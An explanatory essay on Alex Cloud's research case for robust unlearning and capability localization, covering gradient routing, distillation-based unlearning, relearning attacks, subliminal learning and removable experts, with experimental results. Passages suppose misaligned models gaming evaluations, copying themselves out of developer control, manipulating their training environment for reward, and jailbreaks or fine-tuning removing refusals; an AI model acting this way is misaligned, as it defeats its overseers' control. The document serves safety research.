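# Alex Cloud's case for robust unlearning and capability localization as safety tools

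## Cloud's case for changing what a model knows

Robust unlearning and capability localization are two areas of AI safety research that try to control what a model knows, while most current safeguards control what it outputs. Robust unlearning means removing a capability so that it stays hard to recover, even with further training. Capability localization means confining a capability to a known part of the network so that the developer can later delete or switch off that part. Both are mainly intended to prevent misuse, such as someone getting a chatbot's help with a biological weapon, though some advocates also hope to use them on models that pursue the wrong goals.

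Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), has worked on both robust unlearning and capability localization. According to MATS's profile *Alex Cloud*, he earned a PhD in statistics from North Carolina State University and did applied research at Riot Games AI and Amazon in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. The MATS programme pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. Cloud worked there under Alex Turner in 2024, and the two have since mentored there together.

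Cloud made most of this case with others. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the localization method. Cloud is listed first among its four core contributors, and Turner supervised. In March 2025 Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler published a research agenda built on the method. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took up unlearning in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They credit Cloud with suggesting that unlearning be combined with distillation and with co-leading the team, while Bruce Lee ran most of the experiments. The newest paper is *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). Eight of its eleven authors work at AE Studio, an outside company, and Cloud is listed last. The arguments he has made in his own name are mostly in forum comments, which are more tentative than the papers.

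### The basic concepts

Take a developer who wants a model that is good at biology but no help to anyone making a pathogen. The model has learned from a large share of the web, virology papers included. The developer puts together a forget set, here dangerous virology, which the finished model should be bad at predicting, and a retain set of ordinary biology and everything else, which it should stay good at predicting. (Prediction is the yardstick because a language model learns by guessing the next piece of text. Its "loss" on a text measures how wrong the guesses are.)

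Training the model to refuse virology questions only suppresses the capability. The model stops showing it, but the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, still hold it. The usual way to tell suppression from removal is a relearning attack, in which a tester fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on a small amount of the forget set. If the model's virology capability returns within a few steps, most of it was still in the weights.

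Lee and colleagues turn this into a definition. A robust unlearning method takes a trained model, a retain set, a forget set and a body of unlabelled training data, and returns a new model. The new model should do well on a test of the wanted capabilities and badly on an "elicited" test of the unwanted one, given after testers have tried to bring it back. The testers run several relearning attacks at different learning rates and use the result of the most successful one. The ideal is an "oracle" model that never saw material on the unwanted capability. The forget set is only a sample of what the model should be unable to do, and its passages need not come from the training data. Unlearning for privacy, by contrast, aims to erase the influence of particular records.

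There are several ways to build such a model. Data filtering leaves the virology papers out of the training data. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher's virology knowledge has already been suppressed, the hope is that the student learns the biology in the teacher's outputs without learning the suppressed virology.

Gradient routing keeps the virology papers in the training data but controls which parts of the network they update. In ordinary training, every text produces a gradient, a set of small corrections to all the parameters. Gradient routing multiplies those corrections by a mask, which can be zero for most of the network, so that virology text changes only a block of neurons set aside for it. The whole network is still used to make predictions. After training, the developer ablates the block (sets its parameters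 to zero), which should remove the model's knowledge of virology.

Nobody can label every passage of virology on the web, so Cloud and colleagues rely on a proposed effect they call absorption, in which routing some labelled virology to the block leads the model to put what it learns from related, unlabelled text there too. Entanglement makes the knowledge harder to isolate, because a model that learns ordinary biology also learns some of what a weapon-maker needs, and the two may not be separable. Any of these methods may also carry an alignment tax, which is the performance lost or extra compute used for safety.

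### The argument

Put together from the papers and Cloud's comments, the case runs as follows.

1. Training on broad data teaches a model dual-use knowledge. The virology that helps a researcher create a vaccine can also help someone design a deadly pathogen, to use the example in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.
2. Refusal training and classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers) act on what goes in and comes out. They leave the knowledge in the weights.
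3. A determined user can get past them with a jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat the model's training. Whoever holds the weights of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain, can skip the jailbreak and fine-tune the refusals away.
4. So where virology is too risky to hand out, the model should lack it, or should hold it in a part that the developer can delete.
5. That is best arranged while the model is learning.

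The claims about broad data and about safeguards leaving knowledge in place are barely disputed. Anthropic uses such safeguards on its own products and describes them in the same terms. How much it matters that users can get past these safeguards depends on who holds the weights. A company that serves a model from its own machines can watch for attacks and fix the weaknesses it finds, but it can do neither after an open-weight release.

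Safeguards on behaviour leak, but that doesn't show that removing knowledge leaks less, or that a developer can remove virology and keep a useful biology model. Both claims need experimental evidence, and the experiments so far have used models much smaller than commercial ones.

Cloud's preference for acting during training rests mostly on his own judgement. In a forum comment, he described a "suspicion" that methods applied to a finished model will not robustly remove capabilities that the training objective strongly reinforces, at least while keeping good general performance, because those capabilities are "too deeply ingrained". In a footnote, he gave the more precise reason that the smallest change that makes a model fail at virology may be quite different from the smallest change that stops it from relearning virology. There is no particular reason to expect a method that searches for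 the first to find the second. This is a good argument against the common unlearning methods, which optimise for failure on the forget set. It does not rule out a method that optimises for resistance to retraining, and Cloud agreed in the same comment that there was not yet enough evidence. The project he later co-led with Turner also starts from a finished model, although it then trains a fresh or partly scrambled network to imitate it.

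Two of the co-authors have made the case in a talk and a podcast. Turner (2024) said in a short talk, *Gradient Routing*, that networks "vacuum up a large range of capabilities" and that penalising a capability can warp a model's internal structure, hiding the ability without removing it. Ethan Roland discussed the later work in a 2026 episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, *Pretraining Safety w/ Ethan Roland*, which covered what would lead the large AI companies to adopt such methods before they need them.

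### Selective modularity

In an agenda published in March 2025, Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler describe the approach more broadly, as selective modularity. They would impose structure on a network only where it bears on safety and leave most of it as the usual black box, whereas much interpretability research aims to understand everything a network does. For example, they would confine knowledge of virology to a known part of the network but let French grammar be stored anywhere.

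Their tool for this is mechanistic supervision, which uses labelled data to shape a model's internals without changing its training objective. Behavioural supervision changes the objective by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, or by altering the data, so their definition counts data filtering as behavioural.

The reason to prefer the mechanistic kind is that labels are never perfect. Suppose a developer can catch only some of a model's bad behaviour and penalises what it catches. If bad behaviour is rewarded and the model can make it a little less visible, training pushes towards bad behaviour that nobody detects. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler compare this to a teacher who is poor at spotting cheats and must choose between acting on those caught at midterm and saving countermeasures for the final exam. Acting at midterm teaches the other cheats to hide. Gradient routing is like waiting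 for the final, because the developer lets the behaviour form, steers it into one region of the model and deletes that region at the end. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler grant that this gives less power to shape behaviour than direct training does. The main demonstration that it works for behaviour, as opposed to knowledge, is a small grid game in Cloud and colleagues' paper.

They also want properties that a developer can check before deployment. Lack of virology knowledge might be one, since a tester can fine-tune the model and see whether the knowledge comes back, whereas good behaviour in situations nobody has tried can't be checked. Testers can try only some inputs, and one they never try might make the model do harm. But suppose that whenever such an input exists, some small change to the model's parameters would make it do harm on an input the testers *can* try. Then if no small change produces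 harm on the inputs they can try, no harmful input exists.

Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler pose that supposition as an open question. Fine-tuning might teach the model something new, in which case the test raises a false alarm. The test can also miss knowledge the model still has, because they note that one can construct models for which the supposition fails, and a real search covers only some of the possible changes. Most safety properties can't be tested even this well, but the test only supports a claim like "we attacked this model hard and recovered little", which is well short of proof.

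The most ambitious idea in the agenda is "learning without remembering". A developer would train on a broad corpus, route a few central concepts of a sensitive topic to one region, and delete that region afterwards. The example is a physics research assistant that can hold a conversation but knows nothing about human society, cybersecurity or its own situation. Filtering could hardly produce this, because nearly all text contains traces of human society, and removing them would remove most of the corpus. The idea depends on absorption working for a concept as diffuse as "people", and Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler offer that as a hypothesis. It is also hard to picture an assistant that talks fluently with people but has no model of them.

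### Uses beyond misuse

If some version of this works, its advocates think it could help against misaligned models, whose goals differ from what their developers intended. When presenting gradient routing to other researchers, Cloud and his co-authors imagined a model that does technical research but has no knowledge of human psychology, and a personal assistant that can operate computers but has no knowledge of how they work. They proposed a "principle of least capability," which means identifying the risky capabilities each application or user needs and ablating the rest. Roland and colleagues cite a similar, older rule from computer security, least privilege, which gives a user or program only the permissions its task needs.

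A narrower proposal is to remove what a model knows about how its developers train and test it. A model without that knowledge would find it harder to game an evaluation or copy itself out of its developer's control. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler also suggest removing the influence of documents that predict powerful AI will have bad goals, in case models take such predictions as descriptions of themselves.

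Cloud gives another reason for wanting models that lack situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and where they are running. During training, such a model might stumble on a way of manipulating its environment that earns a high reward, and training would reinforce what it did. But a model without the concept of gaining control over its environment cannot learn to do so as a general tendency, so the episode may amount to noise. This argument has not yet been tested, and it assumes that the model won't acquire the concept during training that would reward it for doing so.

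Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler accept that a capable enough model may work out the missing knowledge from the information it is given. They argue that a model that has to derive harmful information as it goes will be worse at using it, and easier to monitor because the derivation has to happen somewhere a monitor can look. This argument holds best for models that reason at length in readable text.

Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler also see a use for removal in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. One kind of safety case is based on inability, meaning that the system could not do the harm even if it tried. Removal that withstands strong relearning attacks would support such an argument much better than suppression, which is a poor basis for it. But they were hesitant to recommend investing much in these wider implications until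 the basic methods had been shown to work.

### The rival positions

AI companies currently address misuse by adding safeguards to models' behaviour and vetting users. According to Roland and colleagues' post on the 2026 paper, companies train models to refuse, run classifiers that reject dangerous queries, and restrict which customers can use which models. These measures are practical because they work on existing models and require no changes to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from broad text. According to the post, however, developers have to retune the safeguards for every release, and because tiered access applies to whole models, a user gets either every capability or a weaker model across the board. Anthropic, Cloud's employer, still uses this approach. When it announced the work, it had not applied the 2026 method to any of its production models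 and was not sure it ever would.

People who favour data filtering agree with Cloud that a model should lack dangerous knowledge and that training is the time to ensure this. They would leave virology out of the training data. The papers on gradient routing treat filtering as the gold standard because a model that never learned something has nothing hidden for an attacker to recover. A forum commenter, Sanderson, argued that as labelling approaches completeness, the choice depends on performance, where filtering "probably wins out", and that the real merit of gradient routing is that it is feasible much more often. The complaint against filtering is that it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, so a vetted biosecurity lab would need a separately trained model.

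The remaining group would improve the unlearning of finished models. A commenter, shash42, made this case to Cloud and objected to the baseline in the gradient routing experiments. Those experiments used RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the texts to be forgotten, to represent unlearning after training. The commenter thinks RMU is easier to reverse than methods such as TAR, which raise the model's loss on those texts, and that beating RMU is therefore weak evidence against unlearning after training.

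The same commenter's larger worry was the alignment tax. Researchers have tried various kinds of modular training before, and the commenter argued that it never caught on because a single combined model that can share parameters across tasks always does better. Leading developers may not adopt a safety method that worsens the results of every large training run. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler acknowledge in their agenda that the structure needed for meaningful safety properties may reduce a model's ability to fit its data by too much.

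## Can knowledge be removed after training?

Cloud set out his doubts about unlearning in finished models in a December 2024 reply to shash42. He had first contrasted gradient routing with "fine-tuning", but corrected himself to say he meant the contrast between intervening throughout training and intervening afterwards. His doubts apply only to strongly reinforced capabilities, so they don't rule out removing knowledge a model seldom needed.

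The reason he gave in a footnote was that making a model fail and making it resist relearning may take different changes. Each possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a point on a map, where a short training run covers a short distance. The finished model is inside a region where models are good at virology. An unlearning method that penalises correct virology moves the model towards the edge of that region and stops soon after crossing it, because going further would harm other abilities. The model now fails virology tests, but it is only a short distance outside the region, so anyone with some virology papers can train it back in. To resist relearning, it would have to be far from every part of the region. Moving it there would not lower its virology scores any further, so a method that measures only those scores will not take it that far.

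Some methods try to account for the distance. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for the small change to the weights that would best restore the capability and trains the model to fail even after that change. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes this approach but reports that existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, much as safety fine-tuning does. In one case, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model treated with RMU.

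### Imitating a model that never learned

Lee and colleagues tested unlearning with the best possible target, a model that had never learned the capability to be removed. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens (word fragments), half English and half Korean, and chose Korean as the capability to remove. They trained a second model of the same design, the oracle, on the English half alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. A developer who had such an oracle could simply release it, so the experiment tested only what unlearning can achieve in principle.

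Next they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps. The imitator relearned Korean quickly and the oracle slowly. A third model, which started from random weights and learned only by imitating the oracle, relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The pattern held at every learning rate tested and in a second experiment, where the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

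The two imitators gave nearly the same outputs, so the difference had to lie in their weights. The bilingual model still had most of what it needed for Korean, and could match the oracle's outputs without losing it. The randomly initialised student had never learned it. This is good evidence for Cloud's suspicion as it applies to methods that train on outputs. It is weaker evidence for methods that target particular internal structures, which this experiment did not include.

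### Distilling into damaged weights

Developers have no oracle, but ordinary unlearning can produce a rough substitute. In Lee and colleagues' Unlearn-and-Distill procedure, a developer suppresses the capability in the finished model, then trains a randomly initialised network of the same design to match the suppressed model's output probabilities on unlabelled text.

They tried RMU and two other ways of suppressing the capability. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and MaxEnt trains the model towards uniform guessing on the forget set. Distillation made relearning slower in each case, and sometimes nearly as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was already poor. That teacher scored 62% on the operations it should have kept and 6.8% on those it should have lost,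 compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) reduces the cost by damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it. The student's starting weights are:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

θ_suppressed stands for the suppressed model's weights and N for random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. The coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. The student starts as the suppressed model when α = 0, and as a new random network when α and β are both 1. It then learns from the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

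More damage made the student more robust but took more compute to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, with noticeable gains starting at α = 0.2, while arithmetic needed an α of about 0.55. The value of β mattered much less. Even β = 0, which only shrinks the weights, could work, so the damage seems to matter more than the randomness.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The saving on labels is more impressive. The compute figure compares UNDO's training steps with those of a full retraining run and leaves out the compute used to train the original model. UNDO therefore saves compute for a developer who already has a model, but a developer starting from scratch would need a full training run and then most of another.

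The results were less clear on a real pretrained model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and tested it on WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological and cyber attacks. UNDO made relearning harder in every configuration, across seven kinds of attack. But scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between robustness and retained ability. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original corpus. That is plausible, but UNDO's clear advantage has so far been shown only in small synthetic cases.

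Bruce Lee drew a stronger conclusion in a personal post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He argues that networks compress their training data into weights that serve many behaviours at once, so removing one capability means rebuilding much of that structure, which takes a correspondingly large amount of compute. He suspects that no method using little compute will withstand a determined attacker. He thinks that damaging the network enough is necessary but not sufficient for robust removal. He offers this as intuition and says he has no formal argument for the assumption behind it, that fine-tuning will reconnect old structure before it builds anything new. His practical advice doesn't depend on that assumption. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones to save on running costs, and suppressing a dangerous capability just before that step would add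 little expense.

### Subliminal learning and UNDO

Distillation can also pass on traits the developer did not intend. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it generate only number sequences. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. Misalignment passed in the same way, even through reasoning filtered to keep only correct and aligned examples. The effect generally failed when teacher and student had different base models. This fits a theorem in the paper, which shows that if the two share an initialisation, a single small enough training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student towards the teacher.

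Lee's post uses this result to explain why a fresh student does not pick up the teacher's hidden capabilities. UNDO's student is not fresh, because its starting weights are partly the teacher's, and the teacher still has the suppressed capability. Distillation might therefore pull the student back towards the teacher's weights, and so towards its hidden knowledge of virology, even on text unrelated to virology. This is an inference that the post does not draw.

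The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because the damage has moved the student away from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) states the condition more loosely, requiring a student that starts "sufficiently close to the teacher". In UNDO, α sets how close the student starts. The most worrying case is the Gemma experiment, where Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 and β = 0. With those values the formula adds no noise, so the student starts as the teacher with every weight shrunk by a quarter.

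Robustness did rise with α, as this inference implies. But it would also rise if lightly damaged students had kept some of the knowledge. One could separate the two explanations by distilling the same damaged student from two equally suppressed teachers, only one of which shares the student's weights, and comparing how fast the resulting models relearn the knowledge.

The original experiments used simple traits, such as favourite animals. According to Nature Asia, the authors noted this limitation when the paper appeared in Nature in 2026. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues have since shown that skills can also pass from teacher to student. They taught a model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which no pretraining text could have covered. They then trained a student on the model's unrelated word lists and general answers, with all digits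 filtered out. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear fit.

That transfer depended on training the student on the teacher's output probabilities, as UNDO does. A student trained on the teacher's sampled text explained none of the variance. Sampled text was enough, though, when the student already had a weak version of the skill, raising accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. The same may be true of a damaged student that retains some knowledge of virology.

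It is less clear how far this applies when training can change all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds the effect only under low-rank training, which adjusts a small add-on to the network. That result alone would be reassuring about a method that repairs a whole network, but in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed transfer while training every weight of a 160-million-parameter model.

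They also found that starting from a fresh network does not fully prevent transfer. In their main experiments on that family of models, 97% of students that shared everything with the teacher developed a stronger preference than any control, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When initialisation and data order both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Distilling into a new network should therefore leak far less than distilling into a lightly damaged copy.

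### What relearning measures

Lee and colleagues take fast relearning as a sign that the capability had remained in the model. Whether that inference is justified depends on a question that Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler's agenda leaves open. If a trained model gives a bad output on some untried input, must there be weights close to the trained ones that give a bad output on some input that was tried? The answer depends on what counts as close, which the agenda also leaves open.

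Fast relearning can also be the false alarm described in the agenda, because a good biology model would learn some virology from virology papers even if its earlier training had included none.

As a control, *SHRED* (2026), which presents another unlearning method, takes a model that was never trained on the forget set and fine-tunes it on the same 40 examples as the unlearned model. The control model's gain shows how much a model learns from the examples alone. Lee and colleagues' oracle serves the same purpose.

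Another attack is to fine-tune the model on some of the unlearned facts and test it on the others. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, borrow this attack from a 2024 paper by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. They unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune on 80% of them and measure accuracy on the remaining 20%. If the model recovers facts that were missing from the fine-tuning data, it probably still held them.

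Even this measure is somewhat noisy. Sondej and Yang found that, among the cyber questions on which accuracy rose under attack, the correct option was the longest one 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other questions. Some of the apparent recovery may just be better guessing.

A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know how much work an attacker would save by starting from that model instead of one that never learned virology. For this decision, it hardly matters whether the attacker's data revealed virology knowledge already in the weights or taught it. Comparing the model with an oracle directly measures the work saved, while testing on separate facts gives better evidence of what was left in the weights.

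### Unlearning built to resist relearning

Lee thinks that removing knowledge requires damaging the model, but Sondej and Yang think this damage is why unlearning fails. A model could become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing that fact, or by losing its knowledge of what a capital is. In one small model, the update that unlearned Paris also unlearned Madrid as the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. An attacker who then fine-tunes the model on related facts repairs the shared knowledge, which also restores the answer "Paris".

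Their method, CIR, removes patterns of internal activity common to many texts before computing each update, so the update mostly affects what is specific to the fact being unlearned. They stop once the loss on ordinary text has risen by 0.1%. In a set of 50 runs, fine-tuning could reverse only the unlearning done after the loss passed that threshold.

On Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, CIR lowered post-attack accuracy on biological WMDP questions 80 times as much as the best rival did, even though the rival was allowed 30 times as much damage. The multiple is less impressive than it seems because the rival barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, so the rival's reduction was little more than one point at most.

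Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They found that common unlearning methods mainly alter the few directions along which a model's internal activity varies most, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified analysis, the share of a change that relearning reverses is about 1 − exp(−cσ²T), where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. Relearning therefore reverses changes along high-variance directions almost at once, but hardly reverses those along low-variance directions within a limited number of steps. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), confines unlearning to low-variance directions.

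Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with CIR on the same Llama model. Accuracy on biological WMDP questions fell from 64.0% to 22.8% and rose only to 26.4% after the attack, close to the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.5%. With RMU alone, WMDP accuracy went back up to 49.8% and MMLU accuracy dropped to 45.5%. The combination held up less well on cyber questions, where the attack raised accuracy from 25.9% to 31.6%. They also tested SAM, which gave inconsistent benefits.

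These results are evidence against Lee's view that robust unlearning can't be done with little compute, and the methods caused almost none of the damage he considers necessary. The results fit better with Cloud's footnote, because CIR and MCU are designed to make changes that an attacker's training is unlikely to reverse, rather than the changes that most easily make a model fail.

But these experiments cover a few hundred isolated facts, whereas Cloud's suspicion was about capabilities that training strongly reinforces. Sondej and Yang used 144 biology questions, and they say that real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. They also expect CIR to struggle with tendencies such as deceptiveness, which rely on the common patterns it deliberately leaves alone. It might struggle with general skill at virology for the same reason. The attacks also differ, since Lee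 and colleagues train on the forget data itself and Sondej and Yang train on neighbouring facts. A good next test would be to run Lee and colleagues' harsher attack on a model treated with CIR and MCU, with an oracle for comparison.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Another approach is to apply something like gradient routing to a finished model. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler wanted this to work because it would make the method easier to try and adopt, but they expected difficulty, since the model's internal structure is largely settled by then. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) attempt it in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* with REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

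REX adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts that hazardous text activates most relative to general text, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to remove remaining hazardous knowledge.

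Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open-weight models. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy on biological WMDP questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4% with the new experts removed. Putting them back raised it to 80.8%, so REX had moved much of the knowledge into them rather than just destroying it. MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly in subjects close to biology. The paper's headline figure for this loss is under three points because it compares the model with and without the new experts, which leaves out some general ability already lost when they were added.

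Deleting the experts alone left accuracy at 62.9%, and the RMU clean-up produced the rest of the drop. RMU alone, with the same settings, lowered the original model's accuracy to 41.6%, but fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data brought it back to 78.8%. A separately tuned version of RMU, Jin and colleagues' main comparison, rose from 44.1% to 78.3% after fine-tuning, while REX ended at 42.8%.

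To get that last figure, Jin and colleagues reattached the experts during fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. The experts absorbed most of what the model relearned about the hazardous topic, so deleting them removed it. Someone who downloads the public model does not have the experts. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned that model without reattaching them, accuracy rose to 63.0%.

| Method and model | Original | After removal | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data |
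|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Llama-3.1-8B (Xiao and colleagues) | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | Other facts from the same field |
| CIR with MCU, Llama-3.1-8B (Xiao and colleagues) | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | Other facts from the same field |
| RMU, Qwen3.5 (Jin and colleagues) | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% | General instructions |
| REX, experts attached during fine-tuning (Jin and colleagues) | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | General instructions |
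| REX, public model fine-tuned directly (Jin and colleagues) | 83.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | General instructions |

*Accuracy on biological WMDP questions, where guessing gives 25%. The Llama and Qwen experiments used different question sets and attacks, so their figures are not directly comparable.*

Fine-tuning on the instruction data was also a mild attack, because Jin and colleagues had removed its life-science subsets, whereas an attacker would choose biology data. REX looks useful to a company that does its own fine-tuning and keeps the experts private, but on biology it gives much weaker protection once outsiders can retrain the public model.

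## Does isolating knowledge during training beat filtering the data?

Gradient routing needs labels for dangerous text. A developer with those labels could leave the text out of training, which is easier than confining what the model learns from it to one part of the network. The case for routing therefore depends on what happens to unlabeled dangerous text.

### How gradient routing works

A network learns by backpropagation, which starts from the prediction error and works backwards to calculate how each unit contributed to it. For any unit v, it adds up the signals from every unit u that uses v's output. Gradient routing puts a weight on each of those connections and lets the weight differ from one piece of text to the next:

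D(v) = Σ α(v,u) × D(u) × ∂u/∂v

D(v) is the error signal that reaches v, ∂u/∂v measures how much u changes when v does, and α(v,u) is the weight. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting an α to 0 blocks the signal at that connection.

Cloud and colleagues turned this into a removal method called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. **Expand.** The developer adds new neurons, with random starting weights, to some of the layers.
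2. **Route.** The developer trains the whole model from scratch. On chosen words in the forget set, the original neurons in those layers learn more slowly, or even get a negative learning rate, so the new neurons do most of the learning. Retain text updates everything as usual.
3. **Ablate.** The developer deletes the new neurons, then trains briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

Cloud and his colleagues first tested Expand, Route, Ablate on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland, about a fifth of the data. In some runs they labelled only part of this set and treated the rest as harmless. Whenever the labels were incomplete, Expand, Route, Ablate made the model worse at forest stories than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 forest stories. With complete labels,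 filtering was the most robust method. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues explain the result by absorption, which they think happens in three stages. First, the labelled forest stories give the new neurons features that help predict forest text in general. Second, those features also reduce the prediction error on unlabelled forest stories. Third, because less error is left to correct, the rest of the network does not learn the same features.

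Cloud argues that routing can work better than filtering when the labels miss some of the data. Suppose the labels catch 80 of every 100 virology papers. A filter removes those 80, but the model still learns from the other 20. With routing, the 80 labelled papers train a removable block, which can then absorb much of what the model learns from the other 20.

DEMix, a rival method in the same experiment, gives some support to this account. It also trains a separate sub-network on the labelled forget text, but it uses only one sub-network per layer for each prediction. The forget sub-network therefore can't help with unlabelled stories, which rules out the second stage. When labels were incomplete, deleting that sub-network did not make the model any worse at forest stories.

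In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one dimension of a model's internal activity. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed.

In the story experiment, though, the unlabelled stories were a random sample of the forget set. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual passages, which may rely least on the block's features.

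### The 2024 virology test

Cloud and colleagues also tried a more realistic case in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, and loss rose slightly more on general web text than on virology. They repaired the model with a short run on general text, then retrained it on two virology examples. Loss was then 0.182 nats above its original level on virology and 0.032 nats above it on general text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement barely changed the virology figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

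A forum reader objected that the comparison was unequal because the repair used many different general texts, while the virology retraining repeated the same two examples, which gave the model less chance to recover its virology. Cloud and colleagues agreed and retrained the model on its original mix of data, which includes some virology. Loss on general text returned almost to its starting level, but loss on virology stayed about 0.1 nats above where it started. The effect was therefore real, but only slightly more than half as large as first reported. An increase of 0.1 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability on average, which is far too small a drop to mean that the model no longer knew virology.

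### A more precise mask

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by changing what it masks. The 2024 version blocked the error signal at the neurons' activations, which also distorted the updates to the rest of the network. It still let forget text change some of the weights that were meant to be protected. The new version, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), calculates every update as usual and then discards those for parameters outside the forget block in every layer.

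Suppose a developer wants to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. SGTM treats three kinds of article differently:

- **Labelled as biology**, such as an article on influenza viruses. The whole network makes the prediction, but only the forget block learns from it.
- **Unlabelled**, such as a history of the 1918 pandemic. Training proceeds as normal and can change any parameter. If absorption works, most of what the article teaches about influenza ends up in the forget block.
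- **Retain**, such as an article on Gothic cathedrals. SGTM switches the forget block off before the model makes its prediction, so only the rest of the network learns. This also trains the network to work without the block, which limits the damage when the developer deletes it.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where the goal was to remove Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the forget block, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas a model trained on filtered data learns from everything the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million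 parameters.

They then showed a trained model Spanish stories without any masking and looked at which parts of the network changed. The forget block changed much more, relative to its size, than the rest of the network. This is the most direct evidence for absorption so far, although the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages. Spanish is also an easy case because it shares little vocabulary with English, whereas virology overlaps far more with the biology a developer wants to keep.

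### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They labeled each article with a single topic, using Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so plenty of biology remained in articles filed under other subjects.

They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on more of the remaining text.

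| Method | Penalty on general knowledge | Penalty on related fields | Penalty on biology | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 5–6% | 38% | 99% | 92 million |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% | 85 million |
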